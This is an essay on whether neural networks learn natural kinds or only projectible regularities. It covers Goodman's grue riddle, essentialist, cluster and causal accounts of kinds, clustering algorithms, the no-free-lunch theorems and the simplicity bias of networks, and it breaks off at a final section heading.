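# Do neural networks learn natural kinds or only projectible statistical regularities?

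## What are natural kinds, and what makes a regularity projectible?

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world, not only the interests of the people classifying. Gold is the standard example. All samples of gold share an atomic structure that explains the metal's color and malleability, so anyone who knows a lump is gold can infer many of its other properties, such as that most acids won't dissolve it. "Footwear under $100", an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, is an artificial grouping. It reflects a shopper's budget, and someone who knows only that a shoe belongs to it can infer almost nothing else about the shoe.

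Natural kinds matter to philosophers largely because of induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A regularity is projectible if the observed cases give good reason to extend it to unobserved ones. Some regularities are not projectible even though nobody has found an exception to them. Neural networks face the same difficulty because engineers train them on a finite set of examples and then use them on new cases. A network that sorts new cases correctly may be responding to whatever makes the members of a category alike, or to something that only happened to accompany membership in the training examples.

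### Goodman's new riddle of induction

In the eighteenth century, David Hume posed the problem of induction, which is why the past should give us any reason for beliefs about the future. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that this question had no answer and needed none. According to *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006), he reasoned that people justify rules of deduction by their agreement with the inferences they accept, and justify particular inferences by citing the rules. Goodman considered this circle harmless and took the same view of induction. But nobody had yet written down the rules of good induction. The obvious first rule is that instances of a generalization support it, so a thousand green emeralds support "all emeralds are green".

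In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) Goodman broke this rule with an invented word. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a fixed time, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Take the start of 2050 as the fixed time. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green, and every examination took place before 2050, so every one of those emeralds has also been grue. However many instances "all emeralds are green" has, "all emeralds are grue" has exactly as many, and they are the same stones. Yet the two generalizations conflict about emeralds that first come to light in 2050 or later. If all emeralds are green, those will be green; if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue. (Nothing has to change color for this to work. A grue emerald that miners dig up in 2060 will have been blue all along.)

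If instances alone were enough, the same thousand stones would be equally good evidence that the first emerald of 2050 will be green and that it will be blue. That is absurd, so something must separate "green" from "grue".

Most people's first thought is that "grue" is defective because its definition mentions a date. Goodman's reply uses a second invented word. An object is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is green and nobody does. The two pairs of words then fit together like this:

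| | Examined before 2050 | Not examined before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Green object | grue | bleen |
| Blue object | bleen | grue |

The first row defines an object as green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is bleen and nobody does. For someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the contrived word, because its definition needs a date. Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the date alone cannot be what is wrong with "grue".

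Assuming that nature is uniform does not help either. If the emeralds of 2050 turn out green, emeralds will have stayed green but switched from grue to bleen. If they turn out blue, emeralds will have stayed grue. The assumption is useful only to someone who already knows in which respects nature is uniform, which was the original question. Speaks mentions a more promising reply, based on the properties themselves rather than their definitions. Being grue, unlike being green, depends partly on whether anyone has looked at the stone. This reply requires an account of which properties are natural.

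Goodman answered that projectible predicates are the ones well entrenched in our language. People have used "green" in many predictions, which have mostly succeeded, and it has become entrenched in a way that "grue" has not. This describes human practice well enough, but it is hard to see why the history of a language should bear on the color of undiscovered emeralds. A community that had always called emeralds grue would have an equally good record of prediction, since every emerald it had found would have been grue.

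W. V. Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) uses similarity to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds when one of the grue ones is green and the other blue, and Quine held that this sameness of kind permits the induction. Similarity is hard to define, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), Quine considered counting shared properties, so that one thing is more like a second than a third if it shares more properties with the second. But any two things are both members of any number of sets, so the count is useless unless only some sets qualify as properties. Deciding which sets qualify is no easier than deciding which groupings are kinds.

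Quine explained our sense of similarity without defining it. People are born with a spacing of qualities that makes some things seem alike and others different, and they could learn nothing without it. It serves them fairly well because natural selection favored ancestors whose expectations came true. Science gradually replaces this innate sense. Quine wrote that "color is king in our innate quality space" (quoted in Khalidi 2013, *Naturalizing Kinds*), but color matters little in physics. Chemists compare samples by their molecules, and zoologists compare animals by how recently they shared an ancestor. In the mature scientific sense, two things are alike to the extent that one could take the other's place in what Quine called the "cosmic machine" that science uncovers (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012).

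This is a better answer than entrenchment because it gives the preference for "green" a cause outside language, but it doesn't fully solve the riddle. Natural selection has so far acted only on creatures living before 2050, and an animal that sorted stones into grue and bleen would have fared no worse up to now. Selection explains why human expectations have been right so far, but inferring that they will be right in new conditions is another induction.

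The problem also arises with ordinary words. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a green leaf is an instance of the second sentence, but people don't treat leaves as evidence about ravens. Quine concluded that a predicate can be projectible while its negation is not. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, places this among the philosophical problems that AI should evade. It proposes having a robot frame its hypotheses in a restricted language, which need not include the sentence about non-black things, and suggests that a baby manages in much the same way. Such a robot would never be misled by leaves, but only because a designer had already chosen a good vocabulary for it.

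### Mill's kinds, essences and property clusters

Long before Goodman, John Stuart Mill asked why some classifications are much more fruitful than others. His example of a poor one was the class of white things, which share only whiteness and whatever is connected with it. Investigators of animals, or of phosphorus, keep finding further common properties that the known ones did not imply, and Mill thought the supply of these "indefinite and inexhaustible". He considered Linnaeus's classification of plants a poor one too, because it grouped them by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers, and plants with the same number seldom have much else in common.

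Khalidi thinks Mill asked for too much in requiring the members of a kind to share an inexhaustible set of properties, since it is hard to say what such a set would be. It should be enough if the shared properties are scientifically important and do not follow logically from one another. Which properties are important depends on the inquiry, as Mill partly saw. Geologists have good reasons to sort fossils by the period of the rock, as zoologists do to sort them by family resemblance to living species.

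A predicate can be projectible without picking out a kind of the rich sort Mill had in mind. "White" is projectible in Goodman's sense, since white surfaces seen so far reflect most of the light that falls on them, and the next one will too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with electric charge. Observations can confirm that positively charged objects repel one another, although a proton and a balloon rubbed on a sweater hardly belong to one kind. Philosophers disagree, though, about whether a kind of Mill's sort is anything more than a grouping that supports a great many projections.

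Essentialists hold that each natural kind has an essence, an intrinsic property or structure that all and only its members have and that causes the other properties they share. The chemical elements fit this view well. A hydrogen atom has one proton in its nucleus and one electron around it. That structure determines which bonds the atom can form, including the bond that joins two hydrogen atoms into a molecule, and these bonds explain why hydrogen is a colorless, odorless gas that burns readily. The boundaries between elements are also sharp, since no atom can fall between chlorine, with seventeen protons, and argon, with eighteen.

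Essences also explain how appearances can mislead. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a metal that looked like gold but lacked atomic number 79 would not be gold. People made a real discovery of this sort about jade, which turned out to be two distinct minerals. Essentialists can also answer Goodman directly by saying that the concepts fit for induction are those that correspond to real groupings with shared essences, and that "grue" does not.

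Biological species used to be the favorite example of natural kinds, but they don't fit essentialism. Biologists have trouble finding any trait that all members of a species have and no other organism has. Even if they found one, mutation or random drift could remove it in later generations, and the organisms without it would still belong to the species. Natural selection acts on variation among members, so a species whose members were all alike in the relevant way would be unlikely to evolve that way. In practice, biologists classify species by ancestry, interbreeding and ecological niche.

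Some essentialists accept this and reserve the term "natural kind" for physics and perhaps chemistry. Others propose that the essence of a species is a relation, such as descent from a particular ancestor. But an essence is supposed to explain why members of a kind are alike, and ancestry does that only loosely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that shared descent does not guarantee shared properties. Siberian Huskies and Border Collies have a common ancestor, but Huskies are built for cold and Border Collies tolerate heat well.

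Richard Boyd's alternative still explains why a kind's properties occur together, but without appealing to an essence. On his account, a natural kind is a homeostatic property cluster, a family of properties that keep occurring together because underlying mechanisms keep them together. The cluster is "homeostatic" because these mechanisms make departures from it unlikely to last. For example, a mutation or a malfunctioning pituitary gland can make a person grow well over 2.5 meters tall, but the condition brings serious disorders and often an early death, so such people have fewer children and remain rare. Some mechanisms are inside the organisms, such as the exchange of genes within a population, and others are in their surroundings. Where camouflage protects a species from predators, the predators keep its coloring uniform by eating the animals whose coloring differs.

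No single property in the cluster is necessary for membership. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and the species may have vague boundaries or change over time if its environment does. Induction still works, on Boyd's account, because the mechanisms that produced the cluster in the observed animals are also at work in the unobserved ones, so finding some of the properties gives us good reason to expect the rest. The account allows more categories to count as natural kinds than essentialism does, and people have applied it well beyond biology (Boyd thought that even moral goodness might be a cluster of this kind). The philosopher Carl Craver objects that human convention partly determines where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms count as the same. If so, the boundaries of the kinds will depend partly on convention too.

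### Correlates, causes and interventions

Boyd's account relies on a distinction between what holds a category together and what merely goes along with it. For example, when a barometer's needle falls, a storm arrives some hours later. This regularity is projectible, and sailors relied on it for their safety. But the needle doesn't cause the storm, so pushing it down with a finger won't produce one. A fall in air pressure moves the needle, and that fall is part of the weather system that brings the wind and rain.

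Pushing the needle is an intervention: it sets a variable from outside, where an observer would only note the value the variable happens to take. The two can give very different probabilities. Suppose that pressure drops on 20 days out of 100 and that the needle always follows it. Storms come on 16 of those 20 days and on 4 of the other 80. An observer who sees the needle down should then expect a storm with probability 16/20, or 0.8. Someone who pushes the needle down on a day chosen at random should expect one with probability 20/100, or 0.2, exactly as if nobody had touched it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks an intervention,

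P(storm | needle down) = 0.8, but P(storm | do(needle down)) = 0.2.

If we could lower the pressure itself over a whole region, and if low pressure does contribute to storms, a storm would become more likely.

The needle is a correlate of storms. Categories also have correlates, which are features that go with the category in some data but aren't part of what makes something a member. Scientists sometimes define a category by a feature and later come to treat that feature as only a correlate. As Khalidi describes, biologists first used "vertebrate" for all and only the animals with a spinal column. After the theory of evolution took hold, they came to think that common descent set the group apart, and they now include some animals without vertebrae. A backbone is still an excellent clue that an animal is a vertebrate, but it is no longer the criterion.

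Correlates are reliable as long as whatever ties them to the category stays in place. If someone carries the barometer 300 meters up a hill on a fine day, the needle drops by about 35 hectopascals, roughly as much as in a severe storm at sea level, but no storm follows. The sailors' evidence was sound, but all of it came from one altitude. Someone who knows only the correlation will take shelter, unlike someone who understands why the needle falls and corrects for the climb.

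### Neural networks and their training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, called weights. The input is itself a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Simple units, arranged in layers, do the computing. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, for example one that turns every negative sum into zero:

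output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is one more adjustable number. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The last layer gives the answer, which might be a score for each category of object. In a language model, the type of network behind chatbots, the answer is a probability for each possible next piece of text.

Before training, a network's weights are random, and so are its answers. Engineers choose a measure of error, called the loss, which is large when the network's outputs on the training examples are far from correct. A program then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. Repeating this many thousands or millions of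 times produces a network that does well on the examples. Engineers often then fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. A company might first train a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on samples of helpful answers.

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, and any rule the network follows for recognizing a dog or a storm is implicit in those weights rather than written by a programmer. A feature is a property of the input that such a rule can use, like a curved edge in an image or the position of a barometer needle. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which the network encodes an input. Two photographs of the same dog may differ in almost every pixel and still produce similar patterns in the later layers. The network then represents them as alike, so it has in effect learned a standard of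 similarity.

Goodman's riddle applies to this procedure. Apart from the extra terms that engineers sometimes add to keep weights small, the loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on all of those examples therefore have the same loss, however much their outputs differ on other inputs. The training examples correspond to the emeralds examined before 2050. A setting that extends the pattern in them the way "green" does can have the same loss as one that extends it the way "grue" does.

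Engineers usually test a network on new examples from the same source as its training examples. That source, such as a weather station or a hospital scanner, produces some sorts of cases often and others rarely or never. A probability distribution describes these frequencies, and the one behind the training examples is called the training distribution. Cases are out of distribution when they come from conditions that differ statistically from those of the training data. Suppose a network learned to forecast storms from barometer readings at one seaside station. Readings from a mountain hut would be out of distribution. The network could be right on nearly every new day at the seaside, which would show that it had found a projectible regularity, and still be wrong on the first day at the hut.

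To track a kind, a network would have to respond to what causes a category's members to share their properties. It could do this without observing the cause directly. Neither a camera nor a jeweler can see that a nucleus has 79 protons, but jewelers infer it from color, weight and the effect of acid, and they change their minds about a yellow ring when it proves too light. A network that relied on color alone would agree with the jeweler about every ring until someone brought in a plated one, or gilded a brass one as an experiment. The question is whether trained networks are like the jeweler, with internal representations that follow the causes holding a category together even when its usual signs conflict, or have only found regularities that are projectible while conditions stay close to those of training.

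## Is a natural kind anything more than a highly projectible grouping?

Asking whether neural networks learn natural kinds or only projectible regularities assumes that the two are distinct. Some philosophers think they differ only in degree. If so, a network whose categories support enough reliable inferences has learned natural kinds, whatever the causes behind those categories.

### Naturalness as a degree of projectibility

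Bare projectibilism is the view that how natural a grouping is depends only on how projectible it is. Sören Häggqvist proposed a version in 2005. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, defends an updated version, which starts from two requirements on any theory of kinds. First, a theory should explain why water, tigers and electrons seem so different from an arbitrary category such as things discovered on a Tuesday. Knowing that an animal is a tiger lets us predict that it eats meat and can run at 65 kilometers per hour, while knowing that it was discovered on a Tuesday tells us almost nothing else about it. Second, a theory should not exclude categories that scientists have good reason to use.

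Valero argues that earlier theories met the first requirement by violating the second. Essentialism explains what is special about gold, but it excludes biological species. Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters includes species but arguably excludes electrons, since no mechanism seems to keep an electron's charge, mass and spin together. Each theory adds a condition to projectibility that some respectable scientific category doesn't meet. Valero proposes dropping these extra conditions.

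Almost every category is projectible to some degree, which is a problem for this remedy. Even knowing that something is heavier than your head lets you predict a few things about it. Valero therefore treats naturalness as a matter of degree that depends on both the variety of generalizations a category supports and how robust they are. Robust generalizations have few exceptions and hold in a wide range of circumstances. Electrons support few generalizations, but these are extremely robust, while tigers support many, most of which have exceptions. "Discovered on a Tuesday" does badly on both dimensions, and "pet" falls somewhere in the middle.

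Some critics reply that certain scientific categories are barely projectible. Quayshawn Spencer's example is element 117, tennessine. When Spencer wrote, chemists had made only six atoms of it, and each had lasted less than a second, so nobody could measure its melting point or density. Valero answers that this limits what we know about tennessine without making it less projectible. Its instability is a robust generalization, and models predict that it would be solid under standard conditions and melt between 350 and 550 °C. This reply seems right, since a category doesn't support fewer generalizations just because its members are hard to study.

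Valero also responds to an objection from Magnus's *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds* (2012). Males of the deep-sea anglerfish *Linophryne arborifera* are small and look so unlike the females that people long took them for parasites. You can therefore infer little about the species as a whole from one specimen, but biologists still have good reason to recognize the species, because its members share an evolutionary history. Valero replies that shared ancestry is a similarity too, and that it supports inferences about the past, such as how closely the fish is related to some other species. But things discovered on a Tuesday also have something in common in their past, so the reply works only because common ancestry lets us infer further facts and a common day of discovery doesn't.

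### What causes add

Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, agrees that natural kinds are projectible along these two dimensions, and argues that the projections succeed because a kind's properties form a causal hierarchy. A few core properties cause a larger number of derivative ones, usually with the help of background conditions, and the derivative properties can cause others in turn. The core properties of gold are atomic number 79 and any of the few mass numbers that make the nucleus stable enough. These determine the atom's radius and how easily it loses electrons. Large numbers of such atoms together produce the metal's color, density and melting point.

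Someone who knew nothing about atoms could still infer gold's melting point from its exact shade of yellow, its luster and its malleability. Khalidi accepts this inference and points out that it works equally well in the other direction. On his account, the inference is reliable only because the color and the melting point have a common cause.

An example Khalidi invents shows how his account differs from bare projectibilism. On a whim, a billionaire has a factory make useless widgets from a single blueprint. Suppose every widget weighs exactly 1.123 kilograms and is 10.456 centimeters long. Anyone who found an object of that weight and shape could predict its length, so the category is somewhat projectible, and for a bare projectibilist it is natural to that extent. Khalidi considers it a poor candidate for a natural kind because the blueprint fixes each property separately, and the properties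 don't produce one another or anything else of interest. He says much the same of "senior citizen" insofar as legislation alone ties its properties together. "Refugee" is a better candidate, because being a refugee has typical causes and effects, such as persecution beforehand and a difficult adjustment afterwards.

A bare projectibilist can agree that the widgets rank low because they support few inferences and another whim could change the blueprint. The two views will often produce the same ranking of categories for different reasons.

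The causal account has difficulty with fundamental physics, where an electron's core properties may go together as a brute fact. In *Epistemic categories and causal kinds*, a review of Khalidi's earlier book, Magnus concludes that we should separate the question of which categories are kinds from the question of what holds each kind together. He counts a category as a natural kind for some domain if successful science of that domain can't do without it. On this view, causes hold most kinds together, but not necessarily all. Khalidi allows an exception for the most fundamental entities, but it matters little for the categories that people usually train networks on, such as animals, diseases or kinds of behavior.

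Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, takes a position between these two. He keeps Boyd's clusters of properties but drops the mechanisms. His analogy is a clique of five friends: if you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there as well. A cluster is stable in his sense if, for many subsets of its properties,

P(the whole cluster | the subset) is high,

and if this would still be true under a range of changed circumstances. (Having "the whole cluster" means having a good many of its properties, and not necessarily every one.) Which changes count depends on the science. An ecologist needs a species' traits to stay together if the number of predators rises, but doesn't care whether they would have done so had evolution taken another course millions of years ago.

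Slater argues that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary for stability. A thermostat doesn't guarantee a steady room temperature, because it can lose power. Natural selection may be slowly splitting a species while its traits still occur together often enough for a doctor or a conservationist to rely on them.

Valero thinks even Slater's definition may be too narrow, and cites Manolo Martínez's variation on the clique example. If three members of the clique are in a tense love triangle, you can't infer anything about the other two from seeing one of them, but if you see two together, you can infer that the third is elsewhere. Some categories in genetics may work like this, because the effect of one gene can depend on which others are present. Such properties support inferences without clustering, and bare projectibilism covers them without adjustment.

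Lemeire, in *The causal structure of natural kinds*, concedes that stable clustering is enough to account for projectibility. But we also use kinds to explain and classify things, and Lemeire argues that these uses depend on causal structure. For example, we can explain why a material never turns into a gas by saying that it is a polymer. Polymers consist of long molecular chains, so heavy that they break apart before they get hot enough to evaporate. The explanation works because only one property of polymers could be responsible for this.

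By contrast, in a causal model of major depressive disorder that Lemeire takes from the psychiatric literature, suicidal thoughts can result from either a depressed mood or feelings of guilt, both of which belong to the disorder. A diagnosis therefore doesn't identify what caused a particular patient's suicidal thoughts. This would be true even if every patient had exactly the same symptoms, which would make the category extremely projectible.

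His example for classification is a kind with four properties, in which P1 causes P2, P2 causes P3, and P3 causes P4. P1 determines membership, but we can't observe it. If something has P3 and P4 but lacks P2, counting matching features would favor membership. Someone who knows the causal order will give P3 and P4 less weight, because without P2 they must have come about in some other way. Experiments by the psychologist Bob Rehder suggest that people classify things this way. Lemeire points out that Slater's theory doesn't take absent properties into account.

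This argument is weaker against bare projectibilism. If each property in the chain depends only on the one before it, then

P(P1 | P2 absent, P3 and P4 present) = P(P1 | P2 absent).

Anyone with enough recorded cases could learn from the statistics alone to ignore P3 and P4 when P2 is missing. The statistics would become unreliable only if conditions changed. For example, if a new drug suppressed P2, the absence of P2 would no longer be evidence against P1, and only someone who knew the causal order could predict this.

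### One world, many classifications

John Dupré's promiscuous realism is more permissive than any of these views. Dupré holds that many classifications are equally real even when they cut across one another. The word "fish" once covered aquatic animals in general, including whales and starfish, and now covers roughly the cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. According to Valero, Dupré counts both groupings as natural because both pick out important similarities and serve legitimate purposes, whereas Khalidi's 2013 book accepts only the second. Valero thinks each verdict misses something. "Gilled fish" supports more interesting inferences than "aquatic animal", which in turn supports more than "wet creature". (This objection has less force against Khalidi's 2015 paper, which explicitly allows degrees of naturalness.)

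Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, suspects that the search for a general theory of natural kinds is futile, and recommends studying each kind together with people's aims in referring to it. This approach fits Dupré's examples. But whether a grouping serves a given aim is still a factual question.

Jade is a good test case because its two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, share some properties but not others. Both have the same distinctive texture and are fairly hard, which makes them inedible and suitable for stone tools. A toolmaker who had only worked nephrite could therefore rightly expect jadeite to make a good axe. But inferences about composition don't carry over from one mineral to the other, because jadeite contains sodium and aluminum, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. A chemist who found calcium and magnesium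 in a hundred pieces of nephrite and concluded that all jade contains them would be wrong about jadeite, and about any chemical property that depends on the difference.

For a bare projectibilist, jade is moderately natural, less so than jadeite or nephrite but much more so than things discovered on a Tuesday. On Slater's view, whether jade is a kind depends on the domain, so it might count as one for toolmakers but not for chemists. A promiscuous realist can accept the toolmaker's and the chemist's categories as equally real.

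On Khalidi's account, jadeite and nephrite are two kinds, because different microstructures produce their similar surface properties. Gold is still one kind even though its mass number can vary, because all gold atoms share atomic number 79. Jadeite and nephrite have no comparable property that sets them apart from other minerals. By Lemeire's standard, "because it is jade" is a poor explanation of a stone's texture, since either microstructure could be responsible. But he doesn't think jade refutes cluster theories, because the two minerals differ in so many chemical properties that a cluster theorist can also count them as two kinds.

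### Can clustering algorithms discover kinds?

Philosophers have had a version of this argument about machine learning. A clustering algorithm sorts data into groups without any labeled examples. In the method called k-means, the user chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for k central points that minimize

Σᵢ (distance from case i to its nearest center)².

In 2023 David Watson argued that we learn to identify natural kinds using clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". Tom Sterkenburg objected that the user largely determines the groups beforehand by choosing how to measure the distance between two cases. For example, if we describe a collection of stones by hardness and texture, k-means will tend to put all the jade in one group. If we describe the same stones by the elements in them, it will tend to separate jadeite from nephrite. Sterkenburg added that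 clustering has no clear criterion of success, and cited a mathematical proof that no ideal clustering method is possible.

According to Mollema's *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (2024), Watson replies that the choice of distance is part of the algorithm and that learning from labeled examples depends on similar choices. He also thinks we can test clusters, for instance by resampling the data to see whether the same groups reappear. He restated his claim to say that clustering is essential to any effort to identify natural kinds. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from the Stuttgart computing center HLRS, jokes that its writer hopes to be using the algorithms that do identify them. The underlying problem is that knowing some algorithms find some kinds doesn't help a user tell which algorithms do.

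Mollema thinks Sterkenburg asks for too much, because an imperfect method can still help scientists approximate the kinds that exist. He also thinks Watson should claim only that clustering finds "kinds", not "natural kinds". People group things well enough for everyday purposes, but they use "water" for many fluids that contain a good deal besides H₂O.

Resampling shows that a grouping is projectible within one population, given one way of describing it, so it doesn't answer Sterkenburg's objection about distance. For example, a group of stones that look and feel alike will reappear in repeated samples from the same collection, even if the group contains two minerals that a chemist needs to separate.

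### Three tests for a learned concept

Each of these theories implies how a concept should behave if it picks out a kind, so researchers can test the concepts in a trained network without first settling what kinds are.

One test is whether the concept supports many inferences or only the label the network learned to produce. Suppose a network has learned to label photographs of stones as jadeite or nephrite. Researchers could check whether its representation of jadeite also helps predict facts that were not in the labels, such as how the stone reacts with other substances. Predicting the label doesn't count, just as predicting a widget's length doesn't count if "widget" is defined partly by that length.

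Another test is whether the concept still works on a different population, such as stones from a different quarry under different lighting. If it fails, the fault may lie with the category rather than the learned concept, because the category's properties may no longer occur together in the new conditions. Slater mentions that the properties of some cell types may form a stable cluster only inside the body, not in a Petri dish.

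The third test is whether the concept still gives right answers after an intervention. Khalidi borrows a definition under which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold everything else fixed. So a concept that tracks gold should still exclude the gilded brass ring, and one that tracks storms should not apply just because somebody has pushed down a barometer needle.

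The theories differ in which of these tests they require:

| Account | Many inferences | New population | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare projectibilism (Valero) | Yes, though robustness can make up for a small number | Yes, as a measure of robustness | Only as one more circumstance in which a generalization might fail |
| Stable clusters (Slater) | Yes, with the number depending on the science | Yes, for changes that matter to the science | Only for manipulations that matter to the science |
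| Causal accounts (Khalidi, Lemeire) | Yes, though strictness can make up for a small number | Yes, where the core properties still have their usual effects | Yes |
| Promiscuous realism (Dupré) | Enough for the purpose at hand | Only populations that matter for the purpose | Only if the purpose involves changing things |

Lemeire leaves open what causation is, so his argument doesn't depend on defining it in terms of interventions. But he assumes that explanations cite whatever made a difference to the outcome, and intervening is the most direct way to find out what did.

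Every view therefore preserves a contrast between natural kinds and merely projectible regularities, though the contrast is weaker on some views. For a bare projectibilist, a network that relies on a correlate has found a less robust regularity than it might have, because the correlate and the category don't occur together in all circumstances. For Khalidi, the network has not captured what makes the category a kind, even if the two always occur together in practice. The two views really disagree only about a concept that supports many inferences in every population anyone examines but still gives wrong answers when someone intervenes.

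## Why does a network extend one pattern and not another that fits the data equally well?

A network's training examples, like Goodman's emeralds, fit many rules that disagree about new cases. Something other than the examples must determine which rule the network learns.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the result with bowls of oatmeal. A learner has to predict whether a bowl is tasty from its temperature (hot or cold), color (bright or dull) and smell (bad or not). There are 2³ = 8 types of bowl, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. Suppose the learner has tried six types and disliked them all. Four of the 256 labelings agree with that experience, and they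 differ only on the two untried types. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it will be right about both under one labeling, right about one under two labelings, and wrong about both under the last. Its average error is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

The same reasoning works for any algorithm A and any training set that leaves some inputs out:

average over all labelings of (error of A on inputs outside the training set) = 1/2.

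This average gives every labeling the same weight, including the great majority that have no pattern. It also leaves out the training examples, since an algorithm could get those right by memorizing them.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between algorithms. Engineers hide part of their data, train each candidate on the rest, and keep the one that does best on the hidden part. Keeping the worst candidate instead would work just as well on average over all possible problems. No scientist would do this, so scientists must be assuming something about which problems they will face, and Wolpert points out that nobody has managed to state the assumption formally.

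*How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* (Lauc, 2018) argues that Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem is a formal version of Goodman's problem, although researchers often describe it as a version of Hume's. The proof pairs every rule that an algorithm learns correctly with a "bent" rule, which agrees with the first on all the training examples and gives the opposite answer on new cases. The bent rule is to the original as "grue" is to "green". Goodman needed only one such pair, while the theorem covers every rule and every learner. But Goodman also wanted to find out which predicates are projectible, and the theorem treats all rules alike.

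Critics have mostly attacked this equal treatment. If all labelings are equally likely, each untried bowl is a fair coin toss no matter what the other bowls were like, so the theorem assumes a world in which nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept that assumption. Wolpert replies that the theorem isn't an argument for it, and that anyone who thinks certain labelings are more likely still has to show that their favorite algorithm does well on those.

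A weaker result avoids the dispute because it doesn't weight the labelings. For any algorithm, there is a labeling that agrees with its training examples but contradicts its predictions everywhere else. On that labeling, the algorithm will be wrong about every new case, while a rival that always outputs the labeling will be right about all of them. So no method of drawing conclusions from data alone can succeed in every situation where some other method would. Any successful learner must have an inductive bias, meaning something that leads it to one rule over others that fit the same data, and that bias has to suit the problems it meets.

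Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a preference for rules with short descriptions is the only bias needed for all interesting problems, because interesting problems have some structure and structured data can be compressed. Wolpert responds that arguments of this type assume one particular weighting of problems, so it is unsurprising that some algorithms suit it. I think both points are compatible. A preference for short descriptions works well in a compressible world, but we know only from experience that ours is compressible.

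### Where a network's bias comes from

One source of bias is the architecture, the way a network's units are connected. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner carries over to the others. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that much the same error-driven learning underlies most of modern AI, from language models to game-playing systems. He adds that its successes also depend on architectures far more elaborate than earlier theorists of learning imagined.

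The encoding of the inputs also affects how easily a network learns a rule. Suppose a network has to learn which of the numbers from 0 to 127 are even. If engineers supply each number as seven binary digits, the rule is easy to learn because the answer depends only on the last digit. If they supply it as a single quantity, the rule is hard to learn because the network has to learn a function that switches between "even" and "odd" 127 times.

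The training procedure adds biases of its own. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that updating the weights using small random batches of examples can shrink the weights on irrelevant inputs. Using all the examples at every step has this effect only if engineers add an explicit penalty.

Finally, an apparent bias in the network may come from the data. Networks tend to learn simple statistics first, such as the average difference between two classes, and only later how several features vary together. Language models likewise learn the frequencies of single words before they learn which words tend to follow others. But *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks just learn whatever patterns are most frequent, and that nature, or the way people collect data, makes simple patterns frequent.

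### A built-in Occam's razor

The best evidence that networks themselves favor simple functions comes from Mingard, Rees and colleagues' *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. Each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, one for each of the 2⁷ possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers estimated a function's complexity, K, from how much a standard compression method could shorten its list.

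They then set a network's weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Roughly, the probability of a function f fell as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K).

This bias toward simple functions is steep enough to offset the number of functions of complexity K, which grows as 2^K. A learner that picked at random among all the functions fitting its data would almost always pick a complex one, because there are many more of them. In these networks the two effects roughly cancel, so simple functions have a real chance of being learned.

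Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias explains successful generalization by varying its strength. In one type of network, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the bias toward simplicity. They trained networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. When the correct function was simple, networks with the usual bias made far fewer errors than networks with the weaker one, and a learner that chose at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance. When the correct function was very complex, all three did badly.

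In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this didn't offset the much larger number of complex functions. Multiplying the probabilities from random weights by how well functions of each complexity fit the data roughly predicted which functions training would find, which suggests that much of the bias is present before training starts. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed similar patterns but were too large for the full calculation.

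This helps explain why networks generalize at all, but the function they find may still be wrong. In the experiments with seven inputs, the strongly biased networks most often settled on a function simpler than the correct one.

### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

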